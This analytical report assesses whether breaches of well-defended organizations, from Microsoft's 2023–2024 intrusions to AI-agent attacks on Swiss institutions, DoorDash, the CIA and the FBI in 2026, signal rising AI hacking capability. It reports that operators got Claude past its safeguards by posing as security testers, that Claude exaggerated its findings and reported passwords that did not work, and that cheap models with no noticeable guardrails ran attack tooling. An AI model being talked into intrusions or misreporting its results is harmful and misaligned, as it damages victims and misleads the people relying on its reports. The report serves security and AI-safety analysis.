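As in the SolarWinds case, a well-prepared customer exposed the breach. The State Department had paid Microsoft for more detailed records of email access and had written its own alert to search them. Few if any of the other victims had bought those records, so they could not have done the same.

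### A forgotten test account

Microsoft's next breach began in late November 2023, and its security team didn't notice until January 12, about seven weeks later. A week after that, Microsoft (2024) announced that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had taken emails from senior executives and from legal and cybersecurity staff. The hackers, who belonged to the intelligence service behind the SolarWinds compromise, seem to have wanted to find out what Microsoft knew about them.

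The hackers got in by guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the account had no second login check and that the hackers spread out their guesses to avoid detection. They then found an old test application with extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to reach the mailboxes. Microsoft added that its current rules would require a second login check if the test system were set up today.

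Microsoft had said in January that it had no evidence of access to source code, but on March 8 it reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems (statement reproduced by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2024) in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*). Some of the emails contained login details that customers had shared with Microsoft. According to a US emergency directive, the hackers were trying to use these details against the customers, and had increased some kinds of attack, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold in February (CSIAC's *ED 24-02*). The technology news site CIO Dive reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise also disclosed attacks by the group.

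The intelligence service that had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds' updates got into Microsoft by guessing a password. It was probably at least as skilled as it had been in 2020 and did not need a harder method, so the break-in may be better evidence of weaknesses in Microsoft's security than of the attackers' limits.

Criminals, a Chinese group and a Russian group all broke into Microsoft's systems within two years. If attackers everywhere had become more capable, Microsoft's main competitors should have suffered similar breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave security too little priority. This explanation is plausible, though the Board's comparison with other cloud companies relied partly on what those companies said about themselves. Microsoft may also have attracted more attacks because so many governments and businesses use its products.

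### Could AI agents find more of these weak points?

Such breaches might still be informative, because AI agents could be very good at finding forgotten accounts and servers. They can check many systems that a human attacker would not have time for. Suppose a company has three weak points, any of which would let an intruder in. A human team that can check a tenth of the company's systems has a 27 percent chance of finding at least one, while agents that can check nine-tenths have a 99.9 percent chance. The chance of success nearly quadruples without any new technique, and a researcher who ignored breaches that began with an old weakness would miss the change. AI agents did use old weaknesses in some of the attacks of 2026.

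This is a good reason to keep recording such breaches, but the earlier ones are not evidence about AI, because people found those weak points with phone calls, payments and guessed passwords. The three cases are more useful as a baseline. They show that even some of the richest technology companies had neglected parts of their systems before capable AI agents existed.

A later rise above that baseline could still have other causes, such as more attempts or less careful defenders. Defenders can also run agents on their own systems, where they have better access than an outsider and don't need to hide. After the January 2024 disclosure, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to old systems immediately, even if that disrupted its business. That April, Joyce wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to clean up outdated technology (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review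 Board*). If a company cuts its weak points from three to one, the human team's chance in the example falls to 10 percent and the agents' chance to 90 percent.

Researchers should therefore count breaches caused by basic failures separately instead of discarding them.

### Separating basic failures from defeated defenses

To keep two counts, researchers need a rule for sorting breaches. They can't rely on whether the attackers used an unknown flaw, because Storm-0558 did so and still depended on a key that Microsoft should have retired. A better rule would classify a breach as a basic failure if it meets three conditions:

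- A specific safeguard was missing or switched off on the route the attackers took.
- Before the attack, the victim's own rules required that safeguard or comparable organizations commonly used it.
- The safeguard would probably have stopped the attack or exposed it before serious harm.

A breach counts as a defeat of strong defenses if the usual safeguards were working and the attackers got past them. If the evidence does not settle whether this happened, the breach is classified as undetermined.

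The second condition protects against hindsight, since an investigator can almost always think of something that would have prevented a breach. The Board recommended practices that were each in use at one or more large cloud companies, but a company should not fail the test just because it lacked a safeguard that only one competitor had. The third condition matters because attackers may get past several strong layers and one weak one, and a company should not fail for lacking a safeguard that would only have slowed them down.

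A researcher who counted the best-known victims as elite defenders would have seven breaches to classify, five by Lapsus$ and two by state groups.

| Breach | Evidence about the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Okta, January 2022 | Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of administrators' accounts, but may not have needed it | Undetermined |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | No missing safeguard clearly identified | Undetermined |
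| Samsung, March 2022 | No missing safeguard clearly identified | Undetermined |
| Microsoft, March 2022 | One account compromised, but unclear how the hackers passed its login checks | Undetermined |
| Uber, September 2022 | A powerful password was stored in a script on a shared drive | Basic failure |
| Microsoft, May to June 2023 | An old key still worked two years after its planned retirement | Basic failure |
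| Microsoft, November 2023 to January 2024 | An old test account had no second login check | Basic failure |

The test removes three of the seven from the count of defeated defenses and leaves four undetermined, so none is a clear defeat of strong defenses. Applying the Board's general findings about Lapsus$ to every victim would remove all seven, but that would go beyond the evidence. Text-message codes were still common in 2022, so relying on them did not clearly fall below normal practice. A better login check also may not stop a bribed employee.

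Avoiding the defender's mistake would have been less certain to prevent the 2023 Microsoft breach than the other two. The stolen key would have been useless if Microsoft had retired it on time, but attackers who could steal one key might have been able to steal its replacement.

Lapsus$ alone could have set off the alarm in the earlier example of fifty elite defenders. Five extra breaches in 2022 would raise the count from the usual five to ten, exactly the threshold, and the rate ratio from 1.9 to 3.7. Removing Uber would bring the count below the threshold. But researchers would also have to apply the test that excluded Uber to the usual five, or they would be comparing a filtered count with an unfiltered one.

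Suppose three of the usual five breaches are basic failures and two are defeats of strong defenses. To keep false alarms below 5 percent for each count, researchers would set the alarm thresholds at seven basic failures and six defeats of strong defenses in a year. The table compares these two alarms with the plain count's threshold of ten when attackers improve in different ways.

| Change | Chance that the plain count sets off an alarm | Chance for basic failures | Chance for defeated defenses |
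|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Defeats of strong defenses triple | 41% | 3% | 55% |
| Basic failures triple | 66% | 79% | 2% |

In both cases the separate counts are more likely than the plain count to detect the change, and they show what kind of change it was. Researchers who watched both would have a false alarm in about 5 percent of years.

These figures depend on researchers being able to classify every breach, which would require much more evidence than victims usually provide. The Board could not force companies to cooperate, and some known Lapsus$ victims declined to take part in its review.

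## AI-run attacks from late 2025 to late 2026

People carried out the Lapsus$ and Microsoft breaches themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered hackers who had used its AI model, Claude, to do most of their hacking. Over the following fifteen months, companies and security agencies described many more attacks in which AI agents did much of the hacking. In one week of November 2026, the Swiss, British and Italian agencies issued warnings about such attacks. These attacks allow a first, rough test of the prediction that AI would mostly harm poorly defended organizations.

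### About thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them. It did not name these victims but said they included major technology companies and government agencies.

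The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude then looked for ways into each target, tried them, and sorted through any data it reached. People approved the main decisions, such as when to start an attack and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

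If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift. There is less evidence that the group became more skilled. It relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download, and wrote little malware. Claude also often exaggerated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results.

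Public accounts of attacks rarely include the failures, but the account of this campaign does, so its success rate can be estimated. If "a handful" means five, the group got into 17 percent of its targets, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 35 percent. But nobody knows how often the same people would have succeeded without AI, and Chinese spies were already breaking into large technology companies in 2009.

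The 17 percent is also a rate per target, and Claude may have tried many routes into each one. In the earlier example, attackers had a 0.67 percent chance per attempt against an elite defender. At that rate, 27 independent attempts on each target would produce the same 17 percent.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's autonomy, and that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also describes doubts about how autonomous the operation was. Outsiders can't check the figure of 80 to 90 percent, because Anthropic did not publish the logs behind it. Even by Anthropic's account, people chose every target and approved each important step, so the term "AI-run" somewhat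 overstates the AI's role.

This dispute matters less for comparing breach rates, because the number of targets and break-ins doesn't depend on who did the work. A bigger problem is that Anthropic counted only the break-ins it could confirm, so the true success rate may be higher.

### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a much larger set of attackers. The three work for Anthropic, which banned the 832 accounts in the study for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second.

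The score does not measure whether attacks succeeded, so this rise does not necessarily mean that more of them did. Someone who used Claude to build working malware could score well without attacking anyone. The researchers also chose accounts they had enough detail about, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as good at catching the more serious accounts, and no better at catching the rest, the share would have risen by the same amount even if the attackers had not changed.

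The study is more useful as a record of how attackers used Claude. Of the 832 attackers, 69 percent used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 (about 6 percent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. So until March 2026, most of these attackers were using AI to prepare for attacks, whereas the agencies' warnings in November 2026 were about agents that carry out attacks.

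Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The espionage group from 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out a whole series of steps. This makes breaches harder to interpret, because investigators can no longer assume that a complex attack came from a skilled team.

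The study has no data on how well the targets were defended or how many attacks succeeded. It also covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out anyone using the cheap open models behind some of the attacks of autumn 2026.

### Students, spies and extortionists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warned that they were not typical.

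One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organizations. Anthropic describes three successful thefts or break-ins, at an education technology company, a retailer and a Southeast Asian government agency. It does not give a total, but if there were no others, the success rate would be about 6 percent. The group also used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and confirmed them in its own lab. These discoveries are some of the better evidence that weaker attackers are catching up with stronger ones. But the group also got into systems through weak or stolen passwords, which fits Saxe's argument that attackers who can find new flaws will still use an easier way in when there is one.

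Anthropic links another group to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian hackers who broke into Microsoft in 2023. It reported that more than 20 organizations appeared in the group's plans, scouting and live operations, and that the group had taken email records from at least eight organizations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organizations, so a researcher relying on that article could easily count targets as breaches.

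Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. This attack raises a different counting problem, because it could count as one breach or as about 200.

None of the hacking operations in the September report used Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. These operations therefore can't show whether the models that did best in tests would let attackers breach the best-defended organizations.

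### Switzerland's changing count

In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on November 24, 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks of this kind. The agency, which is separate from Britain's NCSC, wrote that all the attacks it knew of had succeeded. It released three more counts over the next two weeks.

| Date of count | Attacks | Successful | Organizations covered |
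|---|---|---|---|
| November 24 | Not given | All | Companies and infrastructure operators |
| November 26 | 5 | 4 | Three infrastructure operators and two others |
| December 2 | 10 | 3 | Institutions in four sectors |
| December 7 | 12 | At least 4, including a paid test | Critical infrastructure |

The agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the second count in a broadcast interview. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, pointed out that this count did not match the notice published two days earlier and that the broadcaster had not explained the difference.

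The number of successes then fell from four to three, so the two counts must have covered different organizations. The December 7 count, in Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026), covered only critical infrastructure, and the December 2 count probably did too. In November, attackers succeeded against two of three infrastructure operators and both of the other organizations, apparently small or medium-sized companies. The later counts would have excluded those two.

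Within a week, seven more infrastructure operators reported attacks, only one of which had succeeded. The notice probably led organizations to look for failed attacks and report them, since the attackers almost certainly did not become that much worse in a week. If this explanation is right, a success rate based on the first reports would have been far too high.

Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) breaks down the ten attacks by sector. Attackers got into one of six cantonal authorities (Switzerland's regional governments), an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed against two financial companies. Banks often spend heavily on security, so this fits the idea that better-defended targets withstand attacks. But if the three successes had been spread at random over the ten targets, both financial companies would still have escaped 47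 percent of the time. Five of the six cantonal authorities also kept attackers out, though not all of them are elite defenders.

One victim, the university in Lugano, came forward by name. In mid-November, intruders used a flaw in software for making online forms to take the university's data on about 8,000 users. The university's operational director thought an automated agent was responsible because the intruders had opened all the files at the same time.

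The definition used for the December 7 count also caused a test to be counted as a successful attack. Researchers had broken into a postal-sector organization under a program that pays people to find flaws.

### The same weaknesses in Britain and Italy

The British and Italian agencies did not publish similar counts. Britain's agency reported a "marked rise" since September, which could mean ten more attacks or a thousand. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that some of the British incidents took online services down, while others gave attackers a base for further attacks. Italy's incident response team, CSIRT Italia, described AI agents that broke into a large number of systems within a few hours.

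All three agencies blamed familiar weaknesses, including poorly protected passwords, badly configured systems and known flaws. The law firm Mishcon de Reya drew the same conclusion from JADEPUFFER, an AI-run ransomware operation that began with an internet-exposed system whose owner had not installed an available fix.

The Swiss agency also reported that the number of AI hacking agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. That figure doesn't show how many attacks took place, because one agent could attack thousands of organizations or none. Inside IT nevertheless printed it under a subheading about a doubling of attacks.

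### An attack without a person at any stage

On November 16, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not link the attack to a particular group or state, but it inferred from comments in the attackers' software that they spoke Russian. People had built and set up the software, but it did not need anyone to approve its attacks, unlike in the 2025 campaign, where the operators had given approval.

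The targets were ordinary, as the prediction suggests, but the weaknesses were new. The system used newly released security fixes to develop attacks on websites that had not yet installed them. A business that normally takes two weeks to install a fix is now exposed for most of that time, whereas a few years ago it might have been safe from most attackers.

This speed could eventually matter to elite defenders too. Suppose ordinary organizations install each fix at a random time within 14 days, and elite defenders do so within two. If attackers need ten days to build an exploit, 29 percent of ordinary organizations are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready, but no elite defenders are. If AI cuts the ten days to one, 93 percent of ordinary organizations and half of elite defenders are still vulnerable. Elite defenders would then suffer breaches they used to avoid, even though attackers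 would be using the same flaws. The Swiss agency now advises organizations to install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

Many new exploits don't work, however. On October 21, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did nothing and were probably written by AI.

Google's investigators found that these AI tools give up stealth for speed and leave many traces. That should help elite defenders, who are often strongest at detecting intruders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was also hardly better at evading detection than its predecessor.

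I am cautious about this argument because investigators often recognize AI by its speed and noise, and could miss a quieter agent. At least some attackers already use AI to avoid detection. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild it if they did.

### Perplexity, DoorDash and an internet provider

Three cases that became public in the first days of December involved larger or more technical companies.

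Perplexity, an AI company, described an AI agent that tried to steal passwords and keys for cloud services, apparently so its operator could use advanced AI models on someone else's account. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the agent used more than 40 disposable accounts over two weeks and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It never reached Perplexity's internal services or its customers' private data.

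The same operator did obtain cloud credentials from two other companies. Perplexity did not name them, so outsiders cannot compare their security with Perplexity's to see whether stronger defenses explain the different outcomes. Perplexity also credits one of its own products with first noticing the attack, which gives it a commercial reason to publicize the story. If an ordinary company had simply blocked the attack, we would probably never have heard about it.

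On December 3, DoorDash, the largest food delivery app in the United States, announced that intruders had used AI tools to access customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Bot Mutiny's *DoorDash Says Hackers Used AI Tools to Reach Customer Data* (2026), which draws on reports by CNN and CBC News, dates the access from October 22 to November 25, so DoorDash disclosed the breach 42 days after it began and eight days after it ended.

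*DoorDash says AI tools used to steal user data* (Greig, 2026) reports that DoorDash did not say which AI tools the intruders used or what the tools did. DoorDash had revenue of $4.6 billion in its latest quarter, but a large company can have weak security, as Equifax did. *DoorDash AI cyberattack exposes customer data* (Commander, 2026) reports that the company was already using AI to find and fix its own flaws. DoorDash has not described the weakness, so we can't tell whether the intruders beat good defenses or found something the company had overlooked.

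The last case is an attack on an internet provider that Microsoft did not name. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruders were searching subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft could recover. They took control of three more servers within 13 minutes. The techniques were mostly familiar, but the intruders changed their approach quickly whenever something failed.

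Microsoft linked the attack to an AI program made for authorized security testing, because the attackers' server was running it. Microsoft could not establish which steps the program had taken and which a person had taken. The program's owner has since discontinued it because of such misuse.

Attacks this fast make dwell time a less useful measure of harm. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, but a victim that found the intruder in an hour would still have lost these records.

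### Did the weakest targets fall first?

The table brings the cases together. "Not disclosed" means that neither the victim nor the investigators have said how old the weakness was.

| Target | Outcome | Age of the weakness | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 large companies and agencies, 2025 | A handful breached | Not disclosed | About two months from detection |
| About 50 organizations attacked by the group with two students | Three break-ins described | Some weak or stolen passwords | Unknown |
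| Ten Swiss institutions | Three breached | Weak passwords and known flaws | Under three weeks for the university in Lugano |
| Two other Swiss organizations, apparently small companies | Both breached | Weak passwords and known flaws | Unknown |
| British organizations | Number unknown | Old | Up to about three months |
| Systems in Italy's bulletin | Large number breached | Known flaws and stolen passwords | Unknown |
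| French websites | Some data taken, number unknown | Newly fixed flaws | Unknown |
| Perplexity | Held | None found | About a month from detection |
| Two unnamed companies | Cloud credentials stolen | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| DoorDash | Contact details stolen | Not disclosed | 42 days from first access |
| Internet provider | Subscriber records reached | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The evidence best supports the part of the prediction about old weaknesses. Where investigators have described how attackers got in, they usually blame a bad password or a flaw with an available fix. The French websites are a partial exception because the fixes were so recent. But attacks that use old weaknesses are easier to investigate, so the unexplained cases may include the more skilled attackers.

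The earliest campaign in the table, from 2025, reached major technology companies and government agencies a year before the wave of attacks on schools, small firms and websites, so ordinary organizations were not clearly the first to be breached. The order probably depended on who could build the software to run such attacks. A state-sponsored group built it first. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every kind of attacker it investigated working the same way, helped by free programs that do much of what that software does.

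In this respect, the 2025 campaign was an early sign. Anthropic published its report about ten months before Britain's agency began to see more AI-assisted attacks, and a reader could have predicted that criminals would copy the method. But the warning came from Anthropic's records of how the attackers worked. A count of breaches at the best-defended organizations would have included a handful of extra victims at most, and nothing would have connected them to AI.

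The evidence that better-defended targets were harder to break into is weak. Attackers failed to get into Perplexity and two Swiss financial companies, but they got into DoorDash and some of the large organizations in the 2025 campaign. Google saw similar AI tools used in activity aimed at an American aerospace organization, but Otto's article does not give the outcome. The 2025 attackers succeeded against about 17 percent of their targets, compared with 30 percent for the ten Swiss institutions. The 2025 targets were probably better defended on average, so the difference is in the expected direction. But if the true success rates were equal, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear by chance about 31 percent of the time.

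We also have no measure of how well Perplexity, DoorDash or the others were defended, apart from whether their defenses held. The breaches of the CIA and FBI reported in December are a harder test, because few people would have called those agencies easy targets beforehand.

### A wave that could hide a doubling

If the autumn attacks continue, they should lower the rate ratio, as cheaper attacks did in the earlier model. Suppose automated attacks add ten attempts a year against every organization, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success against an ordinary organization and a 0.01 percent chance against an elite defender.

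From the model's starting point, reported breaches rise to 10.4 per hundred ordinary organizations and 10.1 per hundred elite defenders, and the ratio of the elite rate to the ordinary rate falls from 1.9 to 1.0. If the strongest attackers also improve enough to double the breaches of elite defenders, the ratio returns to 1.9, even though both groups suffer about twice as many breaches that year as before.

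Sorting the elite breaches into basic failures and defeats of strong defenses should help, since most of the autumn attacks with a known cause would probably count as basic failures. But faster attackers make the two categories harder to tell apart. If a company follows normal practice by installing a fix within two weeks, and an AI agent gets in on the third day after its release, the company has not neglected any common safeguard. The rule would therefore count the breach as a defeat of strong defenses, even though the attackers had only become faster. Researchers would need to record how many days the fix had been available to separate breaches caused by speed from those that used a flaw with no available fix.

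## Breaches of the CIA, the FBI and other US agencies reported in 2026

On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used an AI tool called Artex to break into several US government networks, including systems that the CIA and the FBI use. If breaches of the best-defended organizations are an early sign of AI hacking ability, these look like the clearest example so far. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the Times as reporting that many officials and security experts see the breaches as "a harbinger of a rapidly escalating threat environment".

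The account is based on what officials told reporters. Reuters could not verify it independently, according to The Jerusalem Post. The CIA declined to comment to the Times, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not respond (Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026)). China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, but Beijing routinely denies such accusations (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)).

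### A tool that anyone could download

Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, put Artex online in August 2026. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Artex began as a tool for defenders, which hackers then adapted for attacks. Artex has no AI model of its own, so each user connects one. The user describes a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them.

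The FBI issued an alert on November 13 about Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to high-level access in under three hours. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common models on the attackers' servers that investigators analyzed. They are cheap and had no noticeable guardrails when users presented the work as security testing. Attacks with Artex therefore mostly don't show what the most capable models can do.

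Artex typically hits a target with a large number of exploits for known flaws that the owner has not fixed. The FBI said Artex is good at finding systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals and old services. The volume of attempts sets off defenders' sensors, but Artex works too fast for defenders to keep up easily. This description fits a tool for attacking many targets quickly, not one that can defeat the strongest defenses.

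Li said in a statement on October 8 that attackers had abused the program. Li later took the code down, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The security firm Censys found over 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

By the time of the FBI's alert, attackers had already used Artex against banks and other financial institutions in South Korea and Japan, causing national scandals in both countries, so US agencies were not the first victims. A forecaster who watched only American intelligence agencies would have learned about the tool later than one who followed Asian banks. Large banks are often well defended too, so this does not refute the idea that breaches of hard targets give early warning, but it shows that the warning depends heavily on which organizations are counted as elite.

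### Three intrusions in about a week

The Times' report covers three intrusions that became public in November. The table gives what is known about their dates.

| System | First access | Discovery | Public report | China's involvement, according to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department's system for paying farmers | Unknown | By November 16 | November 19 | Likely |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC) | November 19, according to sources | By November 20 | November 20 | Likely |
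| Intelligence analysis system that the CIA shares with ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies | Shortly after the FBI attack, according to The Independent | By November 24 | November 24 | "Quite confident" |

An internal email about the Agriculture Department's "security incident" went out on Monday, November 16, according to *Cybersecurity breach at USDA triggers widespread shutdowns* (Daily Mail, 2026). The incident became public three days later, when *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or whether they had taken any data. *U.S. Department of Agriculture hit by cyberattack this week* (Xinhua, 2026), citing NBC News, says the hackers reached the system that handles payments to farmers.

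Sources who spoke to CNN and the Associated Press gave the date of the FBI attack (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). The hackers might have got in earlier, because the FBI was still looking for the entry point two days later (Cirrone and Spunt, 2026, *FBI probes second cyberattack in months as hackers breach key crime database*).

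If the dates are right, the FBI breach became public about a day after the hackers got in and the CIA breach within five days, compared with 23 months for the SolarWinds compromise. A useful leading indicator has to be prompt, and these breaches easily met that criterion.

However, these breaches were probably discovered quickly because the attackers were noisy and disrupted services. A quieter group's breaches would not be in the table yet. Faster discovery also makes 2026 look worse than earlier years, when many spies went unnoticed.

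### Famous agencies with exposed systems

The CIA and ODNI system searches public and commercial information, such as news, satellite images and paid databases. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quotes a CIA official who said that no classified systems were affected and that the agency had resolved the issue. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless called the CIA and FBI systems "classified" in its headline. A list of breaches compiled from headlines would therefore make the target look much harder to hack than it was.

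The breach may still have done harm. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress, who said that someone who can see what analysts search for learns a lot about US intelligence priorities. He also said such systems are hard to secure because they need to stay connected to the public internet. A foreign spy would want access to this system, but it is probably far easier to breach than the CIA's classified networks.

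The NCIC is harder to classify. It holds criminal histories and records on fugitives, missing people and stolen property, and police forces across the country use it (ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026)). This wide access could make it easier to attack, because a login stolen from a small police department might be enough to get in. Or the hackers may have gotten past strong defenses at the FBI itself.

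The Agriculture Department's payment system would not belong in the elite group under any reasonable definition. There is no reason to think its security is among the world's strongest, even though a large government department owns it.

All three systems resemble the targets that Artex is good at finding. Nobody has published how the hackers got in, so each breach is undetermined for now under the rule for separating basic failures from defeats of strong defenses.

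### How firm are the links to China and Artex?

As officials investigated, they became more confident that China was behind the breaches, but they are surer of this for the CIA system than for the other two. According to the New York Post, as cited by Inquisitr, the hackers' use of Artex each time was a strong reason to suspect China. That would be weak evidence by itself, because criminals and other states can use Artex too.

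Suppose investigators initially think China is 50 percent likely to be responsible. If Chinese groups use Artex in 30 percent of their attacks and everyone else uses it in 15 percent, finding Artex raises the probability only to 67 percent. There is some reason to think Chinese groups use it more. Microsoft has said that state-aligned Chinese groups, including one it calls Salt Typhoon, use the tool. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the Times that China's hackers are often among the first to adopt a better tool.

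Investigators may have stronger evidence than the hackers' choice of a tool that anyone can download. SpyCloud, a security firm in Texas, gave the Times research based on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such a server can contain an attacker's commands, stolen files and lists of targets.

The link to Artex has also become firmer. On November 25, ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) reported that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed that the hackers used Artex. Nine days later, officials were tying it to all three breaches. DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026) cites Amazon executives as saying that such tools leave recognizable traces. Investigators therefore have a good chance of identifying Artex correctly.

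But traces of Artex don't show how much of the work it did. In the attack on an internet provider, for example, Microsoft could not tell the program's steps from a person's. Officials told the Times that AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but nobody has said that the hackers would have failed without it.

Stronger evidence that Chinese intelligence was responsible would make these breaches weaker evidence about AI, because China's services could break into US government systems long before AI agents existed. The FBI said in its alert that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but officials do not suspect such people in these three cases.

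### Two earlier cases from 2026

In August the FBI disabled hacking tools that a China-linked group had used against US agencies. The targets included NASA, the Federal Reserve, the National Institutes of Health, the Senate, and the departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services (DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*).

It is unclear whether AI played any part. Artex probably accounts for little of the campaign, because Li published it that same month and the FBI would have needed time to investigate before it acted. These seven targets should be counted as breaches only if there is evidence that the hackers got in.

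The other case began in March, when the FBI disclosed "suspicious activities" on an internal system that holds sensitive information about surveillance and investigations. Tech Jack Solutions, a cybersecurity news site, says people suspect China-linked hackers but that there is no official attribution.

This system seems closer to a hard target than any of the three that officials have tied to Artex. Spies have wanted such information for years, and the hackers who broke into Google in 2009 reached a database about US surveillance targets. But the March intrusion happened about five months before Artex appeared. If the suspicion about China is correct, Chinese hackers may have reached their most sensitive known US target of 2026 without Artex.

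### Agency breaches before AI agents

The FBI has long been a frequent target of hackers, according to ABC News, and many other US agencies have been breached too. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management said hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, which American officials linked to China. The NSA had lost control of its hacking tools by 2016. The SolarWinds hackers got into at least nine federal agencies in 2020, and the hacking group Storm-0558 read State and Commerce Department email in 2023.

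The Artex breaches look less exceptional when compared with the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. Officials have tied Artex to systems at four agencies (the CIA, ODNI, the FBI and the Agriculture Department). ThreatRoundup cites a report that at least two other spy agencies were attacked on the same day as the CIA. Even six agencies would be fewer than the nine in the SolarWinds compromise, whose hackers also stayed hidden for months. But the Artex attacks may have taken less effort. The SolarWinds hackers spent over a year preparing, whereas the November attacks came about three months after Artex became available.

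A few well-known cases don't give a breach rate, so they can't show whether 2026 was unusual. Researchers would need to count breaches of each agency in the same way over many years, and reporters disagree even about this year's count. *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) called the NCIC breach the FBI's second hack in three months, after criminals broke into its jobs website in September. Greig called it potentially the second incident of the year, but the March intrusion would make it the third.

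Starks also lists a recent intrusion at the NSA. If this refers to the November outage of the NSA's classified internal network, the claim conflicts with Xinhua's report that intelligence officials blamed that week's outages on maintenance and technical changes.

The timing of the breaches is somewhat unusual. Greig lists seven federal incidents in 2026, including a ransomware attack on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an attack on the bankruptcy courts. The CIA breach and the FBI's March intrusion bring the total to nine. Three of the nine became public between November 19 and 24. If the nine reports had come on random days between January 1 and November 24, the chance of any three falling within five days of each other would be about 5 percent.

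This suggests a common cause, such as the single group that officials believe moved quickly from one agency to the next. Journalists may also have been paying more attention, because a week of large technology outages had made people suspect cyberattacks.

### One short of the alarm

These breaches show how much the elite breach count depends on its definitions. If the fifty elite defenders in the earlier example include the CIA and the FBI, and the others have their usual five breaches in 2026, the FBI's three breaches and the CIA's one bring the total to nine, one short of the alarm threshold.

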